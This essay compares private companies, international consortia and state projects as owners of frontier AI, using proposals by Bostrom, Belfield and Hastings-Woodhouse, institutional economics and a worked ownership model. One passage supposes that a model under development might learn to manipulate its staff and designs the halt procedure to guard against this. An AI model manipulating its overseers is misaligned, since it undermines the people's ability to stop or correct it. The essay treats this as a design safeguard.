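# Comparing real institutions when deciding who should build frontier AI

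## The choice between companies, partnerships and the state

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by running text and other data through tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, often for months, adjusting the weights until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying for the training. Deciding who should own frontier AI therefore largely means deciding who should hold the weights.

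In late 2026, companies run the frontier AI projects. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, put five laboratories at the frontier of computing power at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, knew of no frontier project run by a national government or an international body.

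Building frontier AI is expensive, and the cost is rising fast. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power takes about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Josh You (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. The most expensive single training run to date cost only hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, and Epoch AI found that final runs took a minority of research computing at all three developers it compared. Much of the rest goes on experiments. A government that took over this work would therefore have to fund a whole research programme, year after year.

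Companies pay for all this with sales revenue and outside funding. Anthropic told the US securities regulator in November 2026 that it expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030. Its quarterly revenue had just reached $17 billion. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that the company also said in the filing that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations.

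Bills of that size are one reason people disagree about who should own frontier AI. A company that must sell to pay for its chips has a motive to release early, and it bears only part of the harm if a release goes wrong. Haydn Belfield (2024) makes this case in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, and adds that private firms would be making decisions that could affect everybody. Companies may also be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their weights without government help, according to a finding by the research organization RAND that Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. But people also fear what a government might do with such a system once it had no rival at home.

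In 2026 the debate reached the opinion pages. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called for a state takeover, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed one. Two other pieces took intermediate positions. Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) defended public shareholdings, and Khanna's *Who should own AI?* (2026) favored the state acting as a regulator.

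### Three arrangements, four questions

The labels "public" and "private" describe these arrangements poorly, because a state can control a firm it does not own and can own a laboratory that a firm runs. Four questions classify them better.

| | Private development | Consortium | Nationalized development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the weights? | The company | The joint body, or members under its licence | The state |
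| Who pays? | Shareholders, lenders and customers | Governments and companies together | Taxpayers |
| Who decides on release? | The company, within the law | The members, under whatever voting rule they agreed | Officials |
| Who can stop the work? | The company, or a government using its legal powers | Whoever controls the votes, and to some extent any member whose money or chips the project needs | The head of government, or a body that the legislature has empowered |

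These are pure types. Every proposal worked out in any detail modifies at least one of the answers, usually the last.

### A company with the world as its shareholders

Bostrom's "open global investment" model stays close to what already exists. One or more companies develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of mental work), sell shares as widely as possible, and follow rules set by the host government. His fullest example is a single American corporation with three classes of share. All three earn profits, but a class A share carries one vote, class B ten and class C a thousand. Anyone in the world could buy class A. Classes B and C might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C also serving as founders' shares. Foreign governments, including rivals, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per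 cent for any one country. Bostrom offers these numbers only as illustrations.

The host government stays outside the company but keeps its power over it. It can forbid a product, halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety and security standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. In exchange, it promises not to nationalize the firm, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. A government under pressure might break these promises, so Bostrom looks for ways to discourage this. The company could spread its data centres over several countries. It could also give a group of states cryptographic keys, so that the machines run only while enough of those states keep sending their approval.

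He gives practical reasons for the model, starting with the fact that property law is older and better tested than a purpose-built world body for AI would be. He also argues that rich and powerful shareholders would defend the company against seizure, and that a rival state would have somewhat less reason to race if it could buy a stake. He considers the model fairer than an American state project, which would shut out the 95.8 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone holds the same) to 1 (one person holds everything). World share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else scores about 0.96.

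That comparison is weaker than it looks, because both figures describe extreme inequality and the lower one measures only money. If some shares carry a thousand votes and others carry one, control of the company could be far more concentrated than its profits.

A harder problem is that the model needs a host government strong enough to stop the work but credibly too weak to seize it, and in an emergency shareholders may struggle to tell whether the government is stopping the work or seizing it. The foreign keys make this worse because they let other states stop the work for reasons that may have nothing to do with safety. Bostrom also concedes that ordinary rule-making would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials placed inside the company, an oversight board or, at the extreme, a public-private partnership, which would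 be close to a consortium.

### A partnership led by Washington

Belfield's proposal is a joint project of the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. People often call this sort of thing a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but he thinks the comparison misleads. CERN does basic science and can admit adversaries, while a frontier model is worth stealing. He prefers the F-35 fighter programme, in which one American contractor leads, allied governments join in tiers according to what they contribute, and the tier settles how much technology they receive and when. (He also notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns. Others have taken Intelsat, the treaty-based satellite consortium, as their template.)

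The US Treasury, allied treasuries, technology companies and large investors would pay for the project. Allies would also contribute their parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, which runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and above all Taiwan. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. The project could store the model's weights centrally and give users in member countries access over a network, or it could send copies to licensed companies and agencies, which inspectors would then have to monitor.

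The partnership would begin with a pilot of one cluster and one training run, in which it would try to set an example in risk assessment and testing. If the pilot went well, members would pay for a larger cluster every year or two. Eventually the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects in the member countries, though Belfield would not ban them. Chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, and to others a generation later.

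He considers three ways for members to make decisions: a veto for every member, a simple majority vote, and votes weighted by contribution. Each risks deadlock or a vote that the United States loses, so he expects Washington to decide and to notify and consult the other members, who could otherwise only complain or leave.

Belfield ranks his proposed partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven properties. The partnership ranks first on five, including safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse. The national project ranks first on security. The private project ranks first on feasibility, and the partnership ranks last. Belfield based these rankings on argument rather than measurement, and two of the arguments need closer examination.

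He expects the partnership to be safer partly because several parties would have to discuss the evidence before anyone took a large risk. That holds only if the other parties can restrain the United States. But he makes the plan acceptable to the United States by giving its allies no vote, and he doubts that the allies could run a credible project of their own if they left. Making the United States more likely to sign therefore leaves the allies less able to restrain it.

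The cost argument for state involvement is also weaker now. In 2024 Belfield thought that a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company", and that a trillion-dollar one would probably need a state. Anthropic's plans alone now approach a trillion dollars, though spread over years and many sites. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) finds that the laboratories' planned spending far exceeds their profits, but still judges finance unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Governments may have good reasons to join such a project, but it is no longer obvious that companies would be unable to pay for it.

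### A single project under the government

Hastings-Woodhouse supposes that the US government has centralized all AGI development in one project under its direct control, and asks what would make that less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. It might be able to do so without buying any companies, because the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel firms to accept contracts for national defence and direct scarce supplies. On a literal reading, the Act might let the government reserve the necessary chips for its own project, though lawyers contest how far that power reaches. Belfield thinks outright nationalization is very unlikely, because the government would have to either pay market price, which he puts in the trillions, or seize the companies and fight them in court.

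Most of her design concerns the power to stop a training run. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt the run by going to one designated colleague. The post would rotate regularly, and whoever held it would have no contact with the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt would have to explain the decision to the project's compliance and risk teams, perhaps within the hour. A credible threat would go to a board and a senior official within several more hours. The President could also order a halt, but only through the same designated person, because the data centres would have no outside connection through which to switch them off.

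The scheme centres on a board with binding authority from Congress, made up of civilians with technical knowledge of AI risk. Work would pause before training, after the main phase of training, before any use inside the project, and whenever a model was to receive wider access to systems or data. To resume each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe) and win the agreement of a supermajority of the board. A separate team would estimate the risk at each stage, and auditors would check whether the project followed its own rules.

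One advantage of this arrangement is real. A single project can set a threshold for pausing without worrying that the competitor down the road has a looser one. Anthropic's safety policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, lets the company lower its own safeguards if a less careful developer is overtaking it. But a state project would have competitors abroad, and its likely purpose would be to beat them. She thinks that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for much more advanced models before it becomes possible to train them, so that a project which kept her rules would probably have to pause. Whether a President who had founded it to win a race would put up with that is a question the rules cannot answer. (Whether one project is better than several is a separate dispute, which cuts across all three arrangements.)

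### The forms in between

Most of what governments do about AI falls between these proposals. Regulation changes the least, since the company keeps the weights and pays the bills while the state gains some say over release. Belfield describes a ladder that starts with duties to notify the government of large training runs, describe security measures, report large data centres and share safety test results. Higher up, a regulator would approve training runs in advance and could refuse a release. At the top, the answer to the last two questions in the table is largely the state rather than the company, though ownership has not changed.

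Bostrom points out that the US government typically owns no part of defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman, yet controls them more tightly than it controls almost any other company. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, stations its own staff in their plants, and can limit foreign ownership. Writers on AI sometimes call a similar tightening of control over AI laboratories "soft nationalization".

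A government that owns shares in an AI company receives dividends and votes, but a minority stake may not let it block a release, and profiting from the company gives it a reason to regulate gently. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) describe two countries where the state and AI companies are already closely tied. In China, public bodies act as venture capitalists and keep stakes in AI firms. In the United Arab Emirates, members of the royal families invest in AI projects while heading the agencies that guide regulation. In their view, such systems can move quickly, but it is very difficult to tell public benefit from private gain.

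Sitaraman and Parek count state shareholding as one form of "public AI", their term for government efforts to build any layer of the technology, from chips to finished applications. Governments also buy access from companies, as in an American pilot scheme that gives researchers computing time and tools donated largely by AI firms, and fund university networks, as New York State does with Empire AI. Sitaraman and Parek use the term "public option" for systems that governments build and run themselves. Japan operates an AI computing service that businesses can also use, the United Arab Emirates has the Falcon language model for Arabic speakers, and the United States has AuroraGPT, a research assistant. These models serve groups that the market was unlikely to reach, but they don't show that a government can build frontier AI.

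Glenn Lockwood argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the government cannot build frontier AI, at least not by hiring its own staff. Lockwood works in AI infrastructure and previously worked for a government contractor. He was responding to a 2024 report, which Sitaraman co-wrote, that urged Washington to build a complete AI system of its own. He says the main obstacle is staffing. The government would have to pay leading researchers more than the President, and it moves by consensus and finds it hard to remove poor performers. Funding is also unreliable, since a data centre full of expensive chips may stand idle when Congress fails to pass a budget. Lockwood would love to see one of the top government supercomputers train a trillion-parameter model to completion, but he plainly doubts that it would go well.

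This testimony comes from someone with a stake in the industry who says he is an expert in neither AI nor policy. The point about pay is still hard to answer. But the objection does not apply to every form of state control. Lockwood defends the US national laboratories, where the government owns the site and sets the mission while a contractor employs the scientists, as UT-Battelle does at Oak Ridge. He recalls that during one budget failure his own employer kept paying him when the government could not. A nationalized project built on that pattern, with today's AI companies as the contractors, would avoid much of his criticism, but it would also leave the government dependent on the firms it had set out to control.

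### Safety, accountability and security

Safety, one of three standards that apply to every arrangement, is how well the arrangement prevents accidents and harm from what it builds. For Belfield, a safe project deploys no system until rigorous testing has shown that it will not cause a catastrophe. Accident records are evidence of safety, but they can mislead, because an organization that builds little has few accidents and one that hides them appears to have even fewer. Decisions made under pressure are better evidence. Toyota lets any worker on the line pull a cord that stops production, and Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the idea for her project. Whether people pull the cord when the schedule is tight, and what happens to them afterwards, is evidence of how safe the organization is.

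An organization is accountable if outsiders can find out what it did, demand reasons, and impose corrections or penalties. Outsiders may have some of these powers without the others. For example, the US board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities has a legal right to enter them and to receive a reply to its recommendations, but the Department of Energy may reject those recommendations. Formal powers are therefore weak evidence of accountability. Better evidence is how long particular failures stayed hidden, who exposed them, and whether anything changed.

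Security is how well an arrangement keeps dangerous technology from thieves, spies and leakers. It often conflicts with accountability, because secrecy that hinders spies also hinders legislators and journalists. Lockwood holds that companies protect their training facilities at least as thoroughly as governments protect classified data centres. Belfield, writing at about the same time and using a five-level scale from RAND, reported that no company had reached even level three, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or its own disloyal staff. Known thefts, the time it took to notice them, and break-in tests by outsiders are better evidence than either writer's judgement. Even these understate the problem, because the most successful thefts go undetected and an organization that never looks for intruders won't find any.

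## How to compare institutions as they are

Comparative institutional analysis is the attempt to choose between arrangements by how each would really perform. Every way of building frontier AI falls short of perfect safety, accountability and security. A company may rush a release, a ministry may conceal an accident, and a consortium may spend a year arguing about votes. Listing one arrangement's faults doesn't show which to choose, because its replacement will have faults too.

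### The nirvana approach and its three fallacies

In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) used the term "nirvana approach" for comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal, finding a gap, and concluding that the existing arrangement is inefficient. In a passage reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist, he allows analysts to use an ideal as a standard, provided they compare every practical alternative with it and choose the one that seems likely to come closest.

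His target was Kenneth Arrow, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. Arrow had argued in 1962 that private firms would spend too little on invention, and that the government or some other body outside the profit system should therefore finance it. The first claim could be entirely right and the second still wouldn't follow. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, a chapter by admirers of Demsetz, compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches the first contestant and gives the prize to the second, unseen. (Arrow did discuss some problems with government funding, in his last few paragraphs, but they did not change his verdict on the market.)

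Demsetz called this leap the fallacy that the grass is always greener on the other side. In AI policy, the argument is that companies chase profit, so the government should license their models. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, replies that anyone who argues this way still has to show that officials have the expertise, information and speed to do better. People also make the same mistake in the other direction. Lockwood's account of government pay and unreliable budgets is a good reason to doubt that a ministry could train a frontier model, but it isn't evidence that a company would test one properly.

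The free lunch fallacy is calling the absence of something a failure when it may only be too expensive to provide. Arrow noted that markets lack many of the contracts people would need to pass their risks on to others. Demsetz answered that nobody should expect to find such a contract if it costs more to market than it is worth. Zhang's example from AI is a set of 2023 Chinese rules for generative AI, which forbid so many kinds of output that they amount to a demand for zero risk. Users are worse off because their chatbots refuse to answer them. The safety pauses in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan also have a drawback, because they cause delay. They may be worth it, but the comparison should include that delay.

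The third fallacy is to assume that people could be different. Arrow pointed out that insured people take less care, which leaves some risks uninsurable. Demsetz treated that carelessness as a cost like any other, such as the cost of digging up deep iron ore, and leaving some ore in the ground doesn't make mining inefficient. He added that officials are cautious too. According to the Fraser Institute's summary, politicians held back improvements to the postal service because postal workers might have lost their jobs and the politicians their seats. A plan for a state AI project commits this fallacy if it works only under an unusually patient President, as does a plan for private development that relies on executives to give up revenue whenever the safety team is uneasy.

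### Equal scrutiny

In *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994), the legal scholar Neil Komesar draws on the same idea to argue that an analyst has to examine markets, political processes and courts equally closely, because all three are massive, complex and imperfect. *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (Cole 2013) traces this rule to the economist Ronald Coase, who wrote in 1964 that "we are choosing between social arrangements which are all more or less failures". The aim is to find the arrangement that fails least in the circumstances.

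In an example from Komesar that Cole retells, the law professor Richard Epstein wanted courts to compensate landowners far more often when regulations reduce the value of their property. Komesar agreed that there was much to be said for the idea, but he thought it would bring so many claims that the judiciary would have to grow enough to change its basic character. He concluded that most owners might be better off with the legislatures that had wronged them. Plans to inspect every large training run call for a similar estimate of how many inspectors they would need.

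Shaffer (2017), in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, explains that Komesar pays most attention to who can take part in each institution, because uneven participation skews the results. This is useful to check for AI. Unhappy customers can take their business away from an AI company, but people harmed by someone else's use of the model have no business to withdraw. In a legislature, an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake will usually be better represented than a public in which each person has a small stake. A consortium listens to its members, and most people may live outside the member countries.

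Komesar also observed that institutions tend to "fail together", for the same reasons and at the same time. Scarce expertise could cause this in AI. If the laboratories employ most of the people who can judge whether a model is dangerous, a regulator, a joint body and a state project will all run short of them. Moving responsibility from one to another would not help, and might begin what Cole calls institutional cycling. In this cycle, a market failure leads to a government solution, which also fails and leads to calls for a return to the market.

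### Williamson's test

In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Oliver Williamson put the burden of proof on the critic. To show that an arrangement is inefficient, the critic must describe a feasible alternative that would do better even after subtracting the cost of introducing it. If nobody can do this, Williamson presumes that the existing arrangement is efficient. He calls this test remediableness, and he wanted it to correct a bias in economics, which had a theory of market failure but no matching theory of government failure.

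The presumption does not hold if the obstacles to the better alternative are unfair, for instance if an incumbent keeps rivals out by predatory behaviour or a political obstacle arose from discrimination. A critic of private AI might use this exception against companies that had escaped regulation by lobbying. Williamson does not say who should decide what is unfair, and in a political fight both sides would claim the exception.

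Applying the test to nationalization requires separating transfers from losses to society. The price of buying the companies is a large obstacle for a treasury, but most of it is a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders. The losses would come from the extra taxes, the months of litigation and the resignation of researchers. A full account would also include how hard nationalization would be to reverse. A government can sell shares in a company it took over by mistake, but it may be reluctant to give up model weights once its army depends on them.

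The state could try to avoid these costs by leaving the laboratory as it is and intervening only when safety requires it. In theory, this can never do worse than the laboratory alone. Williamson examined the same proposal for corporate mergers, where the buyer promises to run the acquired business exactly as before except when intervening brings a net gain. He found that none of the promises involved is self-enforcing. The new owner controls the accounts and can claim that circumstances justify intervening, while managers who no longer own the equipment may look after it less well. The host government in Bostrom's model would be making much the same promise to its AI company.

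The evidence is mixed for Williamson's broader theory, which predicts which activities organizations keep in-house and which they buy. He counts more than 800 empirical tests by 2006, most of them favourable, but Dagdeviren and Robertson found very little support for it in water and sanitation. The remediableness test does not depend on those predictions.

### A model of ownership and cut corners

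These rules cover what to compare, but not why ownership should affect how carefully people work, since a government could in principle write the same instructions into a company's contract as into a civil servant's job description. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, start from the fact that no contract covers everything. They call the part of quality that a contract cannot specify and enforce noncontractible. This includes the guards' good judgement in a prison, and would include caution in an AI laboratory.

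In their model a government wants a service from a facility run by one manager. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but harms quality by b(e), and effort i into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after its costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. The total gain to society, beyond that from the basic service, is

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

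If a contract could fix both efforts, the two sides would raise each until one more unit brought in exactly what it cost. Writing c′(e) for the extra saving from a little more effort, and likewise for the others, the ideal is

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1.

Without such a contract, the result depends on who owns the facility, because the owner decides everything that the contract leaves open. A private owner-manager can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving. A quality improvement earns nothing extra unless the government agrees to pay for it, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides bargain and split its value equally. So the private manager chooses

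c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1.

The first condition no longer includes the harm b, so the manager cuts too much. Under the second condition, the manager makes too few improvements because half their value goes to the government.

Under public ownership neither change happens without the government's approval, so the two sides bargain over savings minus harm. But the government can replace the manager and still use part of the manager's ideas. Hart and colleagues write λ for the fraction of the gains that the government cannot get without this particular manager. At λ = 1 the manager is irreplaceable, and at λ = 0 anyone could take over. The public manager receives half of that fraction and chooses

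(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1.

The manager is no longer tempted to cut corners, but now has only a weak incentive to cut costs or improve quality.

Suppose cost-cutting effort e saves c(e) = 4√e, effort i on improving quality adds β(i) = 4√i, and cost-cutting does harm of b(e) = θc(e), where θ is the value of the quality lost for each dollar saved. One more unit of cost-cutting effort then saves 2/√e. The private manager chooses e = 4, which saves 8 and does harm of 8θ. The manager also chooses i = 1, which adds quality worth 4. After subtracting 5 for effort, private ownership yields 7 − 8θ. An irreplaceable public manager chooses e = (1 − θ)² and i = 1, which yields 3(1 − θ)² + 3. The ideal is e = 4(1 − θ)² and i = 4, which yields 4(1 − θ)² + 4. With incentives half as strong (λ = ½), public ownership yields 1.75(1 − θ)² + 1.75.

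| Quality lost per dollar saved (θ) | Private | Public, λ = 1 | Public, λ = ½ | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| 1/3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 2/3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

Setting the private yield equal to the public one gives 3θ² + 2θ − 1 = 0, so the lines cross at θ = 1/3. Public ownership is better once each dollar saved destroys more than about 33 cents of quality. If public incentives are half as strong, this threshold rises to about 63 cents. Doubling the value of new ideas, so that β(i) = 8√i, with λ still at ½, puts private ownership ahead all the way to θ = 1. Someone who thinks good safety research depends on strong rewards can therefore accept the model and still favour companies.

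These thresholds come from functions chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody knows θ for frontier AI. It may well exceed 1, which would mean that a cost cut does more damage than it saves. Hart and colleagues note that this is possible but rule it out for convenience. With AI, people worry most about this case, in which a company saves a few million dollars on testing and releases something that does billions in damage. In the example, a government that foresaw such a cut would refuse it, and public ownership with an irreplaceable manager would still yield 3. The private yield would keep falling by 8 for every unit increase in θ.

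That argument depends on the government recognizing a harmful cut in advance. Hart and colleagues assume that both sides can observe the harm and that only an outside court cannot verify it. With a new AI model, both sides may be unable to tell what a skipped test would have found. An official can't refuse a shortcut that nobody recognizes as one, so the advantage of public ownership shrinks where the technology is least understood.

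### From prisons to weapons

Hart and colleagues apply the model to prisons and conclude that there is a plausible case against privatizing them, though they admit their evidence is thin. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51, but the state's evaluators played down the difference because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. At a private immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the contractor saved money by hiring people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. It also broke explicit terms on training, and the government agency did not do all it could to enforce them. A riot followed in June 1995. The New Jersey case shows that incomplete contracts are not the only problem, since even explicit terms give no protection if officials are unwilling to enforce them.

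Of the cases Hart and colleagues consider, weapons bear most closely on AI. They favour private weapons makers, because innovation matters enormously and the buyer can write performance requirements into the contract. But they would not let a private company hold the nuclear stockpile, since it could demand a huge payment by withholding the weapons in an emergency or threatening to use them. A general could try the same thing, but the government could dismiss him at once on suspicion, whereas it would have to wait for a clear breach before acting against a contractor. Making and holding are easy to separate for a missile, because the maker hands it over, but a company that trains an AI model normally keeps the weights. It is also harder for a buyer to specify a model's caution than a missile's range.

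Hart and colleagues say that competition between suppliers is perhaps the most important thing their model leaves out. If customers can judge quality and choose freely among many suppliers, a private supplier loses money on every harmful saving and its incentives become ideal. Competition would therefore help with an AI model that gives its users bad answers, but it would do little about one that helps its users attack other people.

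The basic version also assumes an honest government. Hart and colleagues later relax this assumption and find that a corrupt politician privatizes too much, because a private owner can expect half the surplus and will pay a bribe to get the facility, while a public manager with no job security has nothing to offer. Patronage has the opposite effect, since a politician who wants to reward supporters with public jobs privatizes too little. The model leaves out races between countries, stolen weights and official secrecy. It is therefore useful for studying one part of safety, the temptation to save money by taking less care, but is little help with accountability or security.

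### Private abuse and state abuse

Shleifer returned to the question six years later in *The new comparative economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003), with a less trusting view of the state. The paper starts from two dangers, disorder and dictatorship. Disorder is the harm private people do to each other through theft, fraud, negligence or monopoly. Dictatorship is the harm the state and its agents do, including when officials help established firms shut out competitors. A state with more power to control disorder also has more power to do harm itself.

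Djankov and colleagues rank ways of controlling business by increasing state power: market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. Take a company that sells shares and might lie about its finances. Investors can refuse to deal with a firm that has a bad reputation, or they can sue. An agency can inspect the books before the sale, or the state can take over the selling of shares. Each step should reduce the losses from private abuse and increase those from state abuse. On a graph with these two losses as axes, the available arrangements form a downward-sloping curve, which they call the institutional possibility frontier. The best point on the curve is the one with the smallest total loss, where a little more state power would add as much loss from state abuse as it prevented from private abuse.

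One of their examples is the United States between 1887 and 1917. Courts had coped with most business disputes until railroads and other giant firms began to outspend and outlast ordinary plaintiffs, and sometimes to win by bribery. They think regulation then prevented more harm than it caused, even though industries later captured some of the regulators. They accept state ownership in fewer cases, such as when regulation cannot secure an essential quality or when private control endangers public safety, and they stress that public enterprises have generally performed poorly.

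Frontier AI could meet both of those conditions for state ownership, but it could also make state ownership more dangerous than usual, because a government that owned the most capable AI would probably be harder to restrain than one that owned a railway. Whether the total loss rises or falls depends on the size of two dangers that nobody has measured. A consortium is also hard to place on the curve, because it takes power from companies without giving all of it to one state. It might reduce both kinds of abuse, or increase both if its members blamed one another when something went wrong.

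Djankov and colleagues warn that evidence from one country may not apply to another, because the whole curve lies in a different place for each. Sweden could get decent results from almost any policy, while property in Albania could remain insecure even under the best one. Institutions carried abroad by conquest often worked badly for this reason. An arrangement's good record under one government may be due as much to the country as to the arrangement itself.

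### Objections to the method

Demsetz, who named the nirvana approach, had used it himself. In 1967, two years before he criticised Arrow, he published a paper on why societies adopt private property. He examined how hard it would be for people who share land to agree on rules for using it, since any one of them could refuse, and concluded that private ownership was better. Cole objects that Demsetz never estimated the cost of dividing the land into private plots, and so compared a real commons with an ideal market. Cole allows that the conclusion may still be right. But if even Demsetz could make this mistake, readers can't rely on a writer's stated commitment to fair comparison, and have to check whether the favoured option was examined in the same way as the others.

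A second objection is that the approach favours whatever already exists. Williamson's presumption does so explicitly, and Demsetz's point about missing contracts can have the same effect less visibly, because he only supposed that the contracts would cost more than they were worth. The Fraser Institute concludes that their absence is a market success, which assumes what needed to be proved. A useful arrangement may be missing because the people who would gain from it are scattered or not yet born. The status quo in AI is also not a settled institution that has survived a long trial. Companies hold the frontier because they raised the money first, and their power and products change every few months. The fair comparison is between possible futures, including continued private development.

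New arrangements also lack a record. Nobody has run a frontier AI consortium, so critics can always call its benefits speculative, while supporters can imagine it without the delays and quarrels of real consortia. One partial remedy is to look for realistic failure modes, meaning failures that follow from an arrangement's incentives and have already happened in a similar institution. For a consortium, similar institutions include existing bodies whose members vote according to their contributions. Another remedy is a small trial, such as Belfield's pilot with a single cluster, though members may behave better during a pilot than they would later, with more at stake.

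Analogues are institutions outside AI that stand in for the missing record. The more a comparison relies on them, the more its conclusion depends on who chooses them. Someone who compares a state AI project with the Manhattan Project will expect brilliance, while someone who compares it with a failed government computer system will expect waste. Even careful scholars can't fully avoid this problem. Hart and colleagues concede that in some ways they constructed their model to fit prisons, where quality improvements matter little and inmates cannot choose another provider. If they had started with schools, they would have included competition from the start.

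Even with all the evidence in, a comparison can go wrong if it doesn't state how it ranks outcomes. Cole asks scholars to state their criteria, since a person who cares most about total welfare and one who cares most about the worst-off may judge the same record differently. Safety, accountability and security have no common unit. If one arrangement is the most secure and the least accountable, evidence alone can't show that it is the best, because someone must first decide how much accountability to give up for security.

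### An AI essay by its own standard

Zhang's essay is the most direct attempt to apply Demsetz's ideas to AI policy, and much of it is sound. It is fair to ask advocates of licensing what officials would do better than companies, and to compare the risks of AI with a world that already contains bias and misinformation. Zhang also says that the essay does not judge particular proposals.

When describing the alternative, Zhang first claims only that self-regulation sometimes works, especially when users can see the improvement and want it. That agrees with what Hart and colleagues say about competition. But Zhang then writes that companies under sufficient market forces will go on "derisking their systems automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". To support this, Zhang cites one of Zhang's own earlier articles and a book whose subtitle attacks "free market mythology", but no company's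 record. This is the greener-grass fallacy in reverse, because Zhang rules out assuming an ideal government and then assumes an ideal market by relying on "sufficient market forces".

One of its examples even suggests the opposite. Zhang blames excessive human intervention for the historically false pictures that Google's Gemini chatbot produced, such as black Vikings and a female pope. But a private company in a competitive market made that mistake, and every user could see it. Harms that users don't see, or that fall on other people, are probably harder for the market to correct.

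The essay also stretches the "people could be different" fallacy. Zhang objects to a legal duty on language models to tell the truth, on the ground that people speak carelessly too. But Demsetz was writing about human traits that persist when institutions change. Engineers can change how a model behaves, though doing so has drawbacks. Whether the benefits outweigh them is the concern of Demsetz's free lunch fallacy. By its own standard, the essay shows that advocates of regulation have more to prove, but it doesn't show that companies have less to prove.

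### Choosing the cases

The rule for choosing analogues has to be set before choosing them, because someone who picks cases to prove a point can support any conclusion. The cases must cover private, joint and state control, so that no arrangement goes unexamined. They must include successes, because disasters alone show only that every kind of institution can fail. Each case must also have an official inquiry or a body of statistical research behind it, so that the comparison doesn't rely on memoirs and press releases.

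Researchers can compare state projects that relied on contractors, such as the US nuclear weapons programme and NASA's crewed spaceflight, with a regulated private firm such as Boeing and with international consortia such as Intelsat and Urenco. They can use thefts from the NSA, the CIA and Microsoft to compare security at public and private institutions. Power plants, water systems and nursing homes are less like an AI laboratory, but researchers can compare large numbers of them under different owners.

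The rule also has a bias. Governments order inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, and they order more of them where the public can demand answers, so an open institution may have more documented failures than a secretive one that did worse. Statistical studies also include the years when nothing went badly wrong, but they exist only for services common enough to provide the data.

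## The US nuclear weapons programme

The US government has owned its nuclear weapons programme since 1942, which gives more than eighty years of evidence about nationalized development. The Army built the first bombs in the Manhattan Project, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over at the start of 1947. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. Its weapons plants and laboratories passed to a short-lived successor and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy, which still owns them. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI usually have only the first three years of this history in mind.

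### Speed, talent and civilian control

In 1941 physicists at Berkeley produced the first plutonium, in an amount too small to see through a microscope. By July 1945 the Army had built a new industry to make plutonium and enriched uranium, and exploded a bomb in New Mexico. The programme kept some of this speed after the war. The Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History*, an official chronology of the plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, records that production began in April 1952, about a year after the AEC chose the site.

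The project also solved the staffing problem that Lockwood thinks would defeat a government AI laboratory. It left many scientists on university payrolls and engineers on company payrolls, and the war gave them a reason to join besides pay. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025), an essay in The National Interest, argues that governments should learn from the project's success to gather talent and fund research steadily. But a peacetime AI project would find it harder to recruit, because the people it wanted would already have well-funded laboratories to work in.

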